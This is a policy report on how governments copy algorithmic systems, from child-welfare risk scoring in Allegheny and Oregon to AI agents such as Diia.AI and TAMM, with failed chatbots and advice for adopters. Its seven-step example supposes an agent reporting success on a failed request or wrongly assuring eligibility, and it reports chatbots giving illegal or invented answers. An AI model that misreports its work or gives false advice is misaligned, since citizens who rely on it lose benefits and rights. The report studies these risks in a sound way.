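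Staff who could see the scores also investigated fewer Black children with low scores. But only about 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about a county like Allegheny, where half the reports involve a Black child. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit improved by 0.05 standard deviations ($p = 0.046$), but the researchers had not specified that index in advance. The researchers did not build the tool, but its designers' research centre supplied the scores and the random assignments, and the trial was part of the designers' wider research programme.

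Larimer's tool also gave staff more discretion than Allegheny's, because no score triggered an investigation by default. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, noticed very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

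Something similar happened in Allegheny when a fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones on their screens. It also found no sign that screeners overrode the tool more readily for one race than for another. A government that adopted the software without experienced staff would be copying only part of what these studies tested.

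### Why Oregon stopped

AP published its investigation on 29 April 2022. On 19 May Oregon's human services department emailed its staff to say they would stop using the screening tool at the end of June. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the department said it decided this after "extensive analysis" and wanted to reduce disparities in who faced an investigation.

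The department's spokesman gave a more practical reason. Oregon was moving to Structured Decision Making, a set of questions that caseworkers answer about each family, and the algorithm could not work with it. He said officials had long been considering a change but declined to say which disparities had influenced them. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had contacted the department after the AP story to ask about racial bias.

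Twenty days is a short time to analyse a statewide system and choose a replacement, so Oregon had probably started earlier. The story may have brought the announcement forward, or encouraged officials to present a planned change as a step towards racial equity. Nobody has published a document that would settle this. But Oregon is the clearest case so far of a government dropping a copied system soon after bad news about the original.

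Oregon continued to use risk assessment, but replaced a model copied from one county with Structured Decision Making, which thirty-four states and the District of Columbia were already using in 2021. The spokesman mentioned its popularity elsewhere. The ACLU considers Structured Decision Making an algorithm too, but left it out of its survey because the tool relies mainly on caseworkers' judgement.

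Other agencies kept their tools, including Allegheny, which also advises governments that are considering one. Larimer made its tool available for all reports when the trial ended, a month before the AP story. In April 2024, Allegheny's research summary listed Los Angeles, Larimer, Douglas and Arapahoe counties as users of such tools. Arapahoe was only exploring one in 2021, so it adopted a tool either shortly before the criticism or despite it.

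### What the warning left out

Bad news about Allegheny reached officials elsewhere much faster than news of Michigan's unemployment software seems to have reached Australia. AP sells its stories to news outlets across the country, and a Texas television station posted *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke) on its website the day it came out. Reporters could easily find copies of Allegheny's tool because they had the same designers, who spoke publicly about their work. Allegheny had also published its methods and given outside researchers its data, which most of the welfare agencies in Europe refused to do.

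Openness therefore made Allegheny an easier target than agencies that kept their models secret. The same news agency had also helped make the tool known when it reported the county's assurance that the tool would assist staff and not replace them (Associated Press, 2017).

The warning became less detailed as it spread. AP's first story reported that staff had reduced the tool's racial gap and that the share of Black families investigated had not changed. The June story about Oregon left out both results, though it kept the finding that the tool had flagged too many Black children and the county's reply. A reader could easily have concluded that the tool had made Allegheny's decisions less equal, which the researchers had not found.

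The favourable evidence available in May 2022 was also thin. The main published evaluation came from a Stanford researcher hired by Allegheny County, which described his methods as less robust than a randomised trial (Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019)). The Larimer trial had ended only weeks earlier. A cautious official could reasonably have stopped using a screening tool that spring or kept one in 2026.

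Neither AP story compared the tool with its likely replacement. A 2018 study by Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues had made that comparison in California, using the 7% of children whom each method rated as the highest risk. Of the children in the algorithm's group, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of those in the Structured Decision Making group. Putnam-Hornstein had a stake in the result, and accuracy does not settle the question of racial equity. But Oregon gave no figures for the disparities it hoped to reduce, so other states could see that it had changed its method but not whether its decisions became fairer.

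## AI agents in government

Allegheny County's software shows a call screener a score or a default, and a person then acts on it. An AI agent can take the next steps itself. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) explains that a person sets the goal and the limits, and the system plans the steps and carries them out with other software. Since 2025, a few governments have connected such agents to their registers and payment systems so that people can get a certificate or pay a fine by sending a message.

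### From a message to a certificate

Ukraine's state portal, Diia, has an assistant called Diia.AI that lets people order an official income certificate by text or voice, according to InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026). Suppose a woman needs the certificate to apply for a housing subsidy. A simplified version of the process has seven steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Software turns her speech into text. It may mishear the year.
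2. A language model works out which service she wants. It may pick the wrong document.
3. The portal checks who she is. If someone else has her unlocked phone, the agent will work for that person.
4. The agent queries the tax register, through an exchange layer like Estonia's X-Road. It may enter the wrong period or request more data than it needs.
5. The register returns its records. If her employer reported late, a correct query gives a wrong total.
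6. Software produces the signed certificate. A program that fills in a fixed template will copy the register's figures exactly, but a language model that writes the document could change them.
7. The agent tells her the result. It may report success when the request failed, or assure her that the certificate is enough for the subsidy when it isn't.

If each of the seven steps goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole request goes right with probability $0.99^7 \approx 0.93$, so about seven requests in 100 contain an error. She would probably notice a wrong year on the certificate, but would be much less likely to notice a missing month of income, or bad advice that only matters when the subsidy office refuses her. Mistakes are also more serious when the agent pays a fine, since in many countries a driver who pays gives up the chance to contest it.

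*We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) separates two questions about an agent's autonomy: who starts an action, and how far the software goes before it checks with a person. An agent that starts an action by itself has no message to misread, but there may be nobody watching when it acts on an outdated record.

### Diia.AI, TAMM and Bürokratt

Ukraine and Abu Dhabi publish the most figures about their agents. All of those below come from the governments themselves.

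| Figure | Publisher | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million people in the first month | Ukraine's digital ministry | Users of the agent in the Diia mobile app, launched on 14 May 2026 |
| 2 million messages from over 350,000 people | Ukraine's digital ministry | Use of the portal assistant from autumn 2025 to June 2026 |
| 17 million transactions a year, 96% "autonomously" | An Abu Dhabi official | Everything people do through the TAMM app |
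| 630,000 conversations | Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement | Use of TAMM's AI assistant from October 2024 to June 2025 |
| 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) by 2027 | Abu Dhabi's government | All of the emirate's digital services |

No figure counts wrong results, and published error rates for either system are hard to find.

The Ukrainian mobile agent could at first produce residence records for adults and children and pay traffic fines, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. These were sensible functions to start with, because the correct answer is already in a register. About one in eight of the app's 24 million users tried the agent in its first month. Users can rate each of the voice assistant's answers, but ratings will not catch errors that users don't notice.

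The ministry also wants Diia to suggest benefits and programmes on its own, using data already in the registers, such as whether someone is a student. InternetUA reported in August that the first such service was due by the end of 2026. Serbia's minister had admired a similar feature in Denmark's system. These suggestions would probably do less harm than a registry used to find people to remove, though people with incomplete records would get no suggestion and might not know why.

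TAMM is Abu Dhabi's single app for more than 1,170 government services. Wesam Lootah, who runs the emirate's digital government, says more than 4.5 million people use it (Yovchev, 2026, *TAMM & AI in Government*). In October 2025 the government added AutoGov, which detects when a licence is about to expire, checks whether the holder is eligible and deals with the departments involved. Residents opt in by setting their preferences and giving consent, according to *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026).

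The 96% figure would include any applications that the software wrongly refused, since those were also completed without staff. If 1% of the autonomous transactions were wrong, that would be about 163,000 errors a year. Many of the "autonomous" transactions were probably ordinary online forms and payments, because the AI assistant had 630,000 conversations in roughly its first eight months, far fewer than the app's transactions. Use of the assistant may have grown a lot since then.

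Abu Dhabi has at least one good check on its results. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when a resident sends a photo of a broken streetlight, the department responsible cannot close the request until the resident confirms the repair. In health care, Rashid reports that Abu Dhabi's rules let clinics share medical records without written consent, and that it is unclear whether patients can refuse AI analysis of their records while still letting doctors use them for treatment.

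Estonia planned its assistant, Bürokratt, several years before Diia.AI and TAMM. Parazzoli and Monge group the three together, but Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer, says that Estonia does not yet have an agentic state app. Both descriptions make sense if Bürokratt mostly answers questions and passes people on to agencies. Comparable figures for its use, errors or cost are hard to find.

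Estonia may be ahead in keeping track of AI agents. In June 2026 its government said it planned to give them digital identities so that it could trace their decisions (Aldane, 2026, *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*). An X-Road log already shows which organisation asked for a record. An identity for each agent could also show whether an official or an agent asked, and which agent. An auditor could then find all the decisions a faulty agent had made, although the identity would not show whether a decision was right.

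### Who carries the idea

Ilves and his colleagues founded the Agentic State initiative in 2025 and published a white paper that May, with contributors from Germany, Estonia and the World Bank. Ilves had advised Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, on AI. In September 2025 Fedorov said that Ukraine wanted to become the world's first agentic state. The next month the initiative presented a longer version of the paper in Tallinn, with Fedorov among the contributors. This history comes from a Ukrainian news site's summary of an interview with Ilves, *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"* ("Ukraine is among the top five countries experimenting with the 'agentic state'").

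The people who promoted the idea and the officials who adopted it were therefore partly the same. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, the former Estonian president and Luukas Ilves's father, helped promote X-Road, which his country had already used for years. The Agentic State paper, by contrast, described a kind of government that did not yet exist anywhere. Luukas Ilves still says that no country has achieved the full transformation the paper describes.

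The Agentic State also runs the *Observatory*, a website that tracks projects around the world. Software updates it every day, and according to the site, AI assesses the entries, which may contain errors. Ilves says his team follows hundreds of government agents. The list could also spread news of failure if it recorded closures as carefully as launches.

The initiative's website also hosts RADAR, a World Bank-led benchmark covering 166 countries. It measures how well AI systems can find information about public services and how well they can use those services. Parazzoli and Monge report that AI systems described services better than they could use them in every country, and that the gap was as large in rich countries as in poor ones. If RADAR comes to work like the older rankings, governments could raise their scores by opening more services to outside agents, whether or not they can handle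 the resulting applications.

Suppliers and consultants are also active. Microsoft's AI tour presented TAMM as a success story in February 2025, according to *Department Of Government Enablement Showcases Abu Dhabi’s AI Leadership* (The Brand Berries, 2025), a repost of the department's press release. OpenAI has worked with Abu Dhabi's government since early 2026, with the aim of processing requests in minutes instead of days (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). TAMM also won a prize from a United Nations-backed competition in 2025. A global vote chose the winners (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025), so the prize is better evidence of popularity than of accuracy.

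In *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* (Al Hammadi, 2026), partners at the consultancy Deloitte say that every action an agent takes should be explainable and open to audit, and that people should oversee the riskier decisions. The advice is sound, though Deloitte also sells agents that run on Abu Dhabi's platform. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report it had used AI to prepare for the Australian government, on a system that penalises jobseekers, after a researcher found that it cited academic work that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from the court judgment on Robodebt.

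In October 2026 Abu Dhabi set up TAMM Global, a private company that will offer the emirate's government AI platform to other governments for the first time, according to TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to take government AI platform worldwide* (2026). MOSIP, by contrast, gives away its identity software, and anyone can read the code. A buyer of a commercial product will probably see only what the contract allows.

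#### Governments that cite each other

Governments still rarely say that they modelled an AI agent on another government's, but officials do collect foreign examples. In a column for RBC-Ukraine, *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026), Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer at Ukraine's digital ministry, listed examples from five countries, none of them failures. He praised Singapore, where about 80% of 150,000 officials use a government chatbot, and Japan, which is giving an AI platform to about 180,000 staff. He also cited Britain for Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations and has saved more than £500,000, and the United Arab Emirates for its plan to move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agents within two years.

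Kyslyi seems to misread an American figure. He writes that American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, of which 445 had a high impact on efficiency. American federal rules use the term "high-impact" for AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety, and agencies must take extra precautions with it. If the 445 are the uses that agencies labelled this way, he presented the riskiest systems to Ukrainian readers as the most successful.

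Abu Dhabi receives delegations from Europe and South Asia. Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official there, told Rashid that the visitors often ask how the emirate got its departments to cooperate. The question matters because countries that copied Britain's digital unit could not easily copy the unit's power over departments. Stanciuc argues that TAMM depends on an absolute monarchy that can reorganise the state in a way no democracy could. Ukraine, a democracy, also has an agent, though with far fewer services. The emirate's power over its departments is probably a better explanation for how much TAMM covers than for whether a government can build an agent at all.

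So far the idea of using AI agents in government has spread mainly by emulation and competition. Abu Dhabi wants to be the first "AI-native" government, and Ukraine wants to be the first agentic state. A draft Ukrainian strategy sets the goal of being among the leading countries by 2030. Governments cannot have learned much from each other's results because there are still so few.

### AI that reviews regulations

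Some American governments use AI to decide which of their own rules to repeal. The software compares each regulation with the law behind it and flags duplicates, contradictions and requirements that the law does not demand. Ohio was an early user, with Deloitte's RegExplorer tool. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a review by what he called the first "agentic AI" of its kind in the nation, from the start-up Vulcan Technologies.

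Virginia's announcement also said that officials had cut the state's regulatory requirements by more than a quarter before the new tool arrived, so other states should not credit the AI with that cut. It is unclear whether Virginia copied Ohio, because the two states used different suppliers.

The Washington Post reported the same month that the federal DOGE had built a similar tool and hoped to use it to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations. A housing department employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places.

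Errors in this kind of work may be unusually hard to detect. A person who loses a benefit knows it and can appeal, but a state that wrongly repeals a safety rule doesn't write to the people the rule protected. The harm may come years later and look like an accident. Another state considering the same approach would therefore need to know how many flagged rules the lawyers rejected, but published figures are hard to find.

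### Chatbots that governments withdrew or corrected

The best-documented failures so far involve chatbots that answer questions, not agents that act. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that the chatbot told employers they could take some of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The city added warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down to save money.

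New York acted on the published failure of its own chatbot only after nearly two years and a change of mayor. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI services, and during those two years Microsoft's 2025 tour presented Abu Dhabi as a success. Officials who learn about AI mainly at such sales events will hear only about successes, because a vendor is unlikely to feature a failure like New York's.

The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's welfare department had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including one meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work and another meant to speed up disability payments. The newspaper got the information through a freedom of information request, so a foreign official could not easily have learned of it earlier. Kyslyi's column appeared a year and a half later, and its only British example was the savings from Consult.

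Canada's Auditor General tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, and reported in October 2025 that it had answered two of six questions correctly. Six questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the test is a rare case of an outside auditor checking a government chatbot's answers. The same audit found that the agency's telephone staff were right about 17% of the time on general questions about personal tax. A government that judges a chatbot against perfect answers rather than against its own call centre could therefore reject a system that would have helped people.

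Alaska's courts built an AI assistant to help people deal with a dead relative's estate. They expected the work to take about three months, but it took more than a year, NBC News reported in January 2026. The courts found problems in testing, before the public did. For example, the assistant invented a law school in Alaska, which has none. The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking the answers by hand took too long. Alaska's caution seems to have come from its own tests and not from New York's example.

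It is hard to find a later adopter that names any of these failures as a reason for changing its plans. One fair explanation is that the models have improved a great deal. An official reading in 2026 about New York's 2023 chatbot can reasonably answer that it is weak evidence about current software. That answer works for invented laws and wrong advice on wages, but less well for outdated registers, unclear responsibility or slow appeals, which ruined people's finances under Robodebt without any AI.

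### How agents differ from earlier copied systems

Evidence of weaknesses in Aadhaar, proxy means tests and Allegheny's tool existed before many of the later adoptions, but governments are adopting AI agents before anyone has studied their weaknesses. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 recent and highly cited papers on AI in government, and none of them studied an agentic system.

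One classification divides systems into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. People write the rules for hand-coded systems, as they did for Robodebt. Glass-box and black-box systems learn their rules from data, but an expert can read those rules only in a glass-box system. General-purpose systems include large language models, and agentic systems use such models to carry out tasks.

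In 50 of the 91 papers (55%), a reader could not tell which type of system the researchers had studied. About 31% used one type to motivate the research and then studied another. For example, a paper might warn about secret risk scores and then examine a benefits calculator with published rules. In 41%, the conclusions were broader than the evidence supported. An official looking for research on "AI in welfare" could easily apply a finding about one type to another, where it could be misleading in either direction.

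Results from agents will also come too late to guide the current round of adopters. Ilves expects savings within one to two years and full results only after several. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its federal operations to agents by about the time he expects the first savings.

#### Errors that several states share

Australia and Michigan independently made the same mistake of spreading income evenly over time. Governments that build on the same language model could share mistakes that come from the model. Britain's Consult has run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026), and OpenAI also works with Abu Dhabi. Britain has a separate agreement with Anthropic.

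Suppose two governments each have an agent that gets 5% of a certain type of case wrong, and one of them uses the other's agent as a second opinion. If $e$ is the error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' errors, the chance that both are wrong about a case is

$$P = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and both agents are wrong in 0.25% of cases, so the second agent catches 95% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 3.1% of cases and the second agent catches only 38%. These figures are invented, but errors are correlated even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one large set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

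Shared models could also make it easier to learn from failure. The Dutch tax authority's model was of little use as a warning to Sweden, which could say that its own model was technically different. Two agencies that run the same version of a model can't say that so easily. A fault found in one country would be a reason to test for it in all the others, and the supplier could fix it everywhere at once. But this works only if governments disclose which model they use and the supplier tells its other customers about faults.

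Some governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Ukraine's ministry is developing its own language model, Siaivo, with the mobile operator Kyivstar, citing data protection and national security as reasons. A national model would be less likely to make the same errors as models used in other states, but it would also have fewer users to find its faults.

#### Software that changes after purchase

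A government that copied X-Road or MOSIP got code that stayed the same until its own staff updated it. Companies regularly update or retire the language models behind agents, and a model's behaviour can change even if its name does not. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Critics replied that the newer version had not lost a skill but had switched from mostly saying yes to mostly saying no. A similar shift would still be serious in a benefits office, because a model that began to favour "not eligible" could refuse many people without any change in the law.

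One country's evaluation of an AI agent may be out of date by the time another country buys the agent. Newer models are usually better, so the evaluation may well understate the agent's current performance. But the adopter cannot know whether the results have improved or worsened without rerunning the tests on its own cases.

Privacy International reports that British officials call their work with AI companies "collaborations" rather than procurement because they intend to develop the tools further. A tender normally produces public documents that state what the supplier must deliver. If an informal partnership produces fewer of these, other governments have less to read before they copy the system.

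### The case for moving fast

Ilves thinks inaction is the main risk. He says in his interview that attackers already use agents to break into systems and to trick people with fake calls that seem to come from someone they trust, so governments need defences that react just as fast. He also thinks agents are most useful where officials have to exercise judgement, which older software could not do. His example is a Ukrainian construction app that cut the time to get a building certificate to 15 minutes.

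Citizens will also use agents whether or not their government has one. Parazzoli and Monge describe people who paste links to government pages into ChatGPT and ask it to deal with the forms. Agents can file applications, appeals and information requests far faster than people, and an office that still reads everything by hand could fall months behind. The office cannot choose the citizen's model or see the instructions given to it, and it may not know whether the person meant what the agent submitted. Some governments may therefore need their own agents to keep up.

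Slow services harm people too, and audits of software rarely measure that harm. Canada's telephone advisers gave wrong answers to most of the Auditor General's general tax questions. Kyslyi told Euronews that the war was speeding up Ukraine's use of AI because people depend on public services. A country under attack has good reason not to wait for a five-year evaluation.

These arguments support some uses much more than others. The threat from attackers is a reason to use AI for security and identity checks, but it has little bearing on whether an agent should decide who gets a disability payment. Agents that issue records, book appointments or sort incoming forms can do a lot of good, and officials can easily reverse most of their errors. The evidence for letting agents refuse, reduce or reclaim benefits is much weaker, and the earlier cases show how long errors in those decisions can last.

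Waiting also has advantages for a government in a position to do so. In the model by Volden, Ting and Carpenter, some governments let others experiment and then copy what works. Governments that adopt agents later would get better models as well as more evidence. If every government waited there would be no evidence, but Ukraine, Abu Dhabi and others have already chosen to go first. Ilves himself calls the wish to be first mostly marketing and says countries gain more by sharing their experience. The OECD working group, whose members come from governments that are trying agents, also thinks the technology is developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe.

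### What an adopter could ask an originator

Before copying an agent, officials could ask the government that built it for its error rates, both overall and separately for old people, migrants, people with disabilities and people who speak a minority language. That government would have to check a random sample of cases by hand, including cases where nobody complained. If a sample of $n$ cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Three hundred cases without an error therefore only rule out an error rate above 1%. Each group needs its own sample of that size, because a high error rate in a small group may barely change the average.

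The number of appeals is useful only alongside the number of refusals and the share of appeals that succeeded. In Serbia few people appealed, but the World Bank still treated the appeals procedure as a safeguard. A high success rate suggests that many people who did not appeal also received wrong decisions, though people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The adopter should also ask how long appeals took and whether people were paid while they waited.

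Logs matter more for agents than for older software because an agent can handle the same request differently on different days. A good log would record the model version, the data the agent read, each action it took and the name of any official who approved the result. The originator could show adopters a few real logs with personal details removed. If the originator can't reconstruct why its agent refused someone, an adopter won't be able to either.

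Exit terms should cover what happens when the supplier retires the model, raises the price or goes out of business. Parazzoli and Monge warn that governments can become dependent on the companies that connect agents to departments' data and procedures, and on the makers of the models. The adopter needs to know who owns the instructions, test cases and logs, how much notice it will get before the model changes, and whether enough trained staff would remain to do the work by hand. Indiana was able to cancel its contract with IBM partly because people could still process the applications.

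Officials could also ask the government that built the system which versions it abandoned, and why. Britain's dropped prototypes and Alaska's early drafts would probably help another government more than a demonstration of the finished product. The government that built the system may refuse to answer, especially if it now sells the system, as Abu Dhabi does. Officials could then ask a former customer why it stopped using the product, if the seller will name one.
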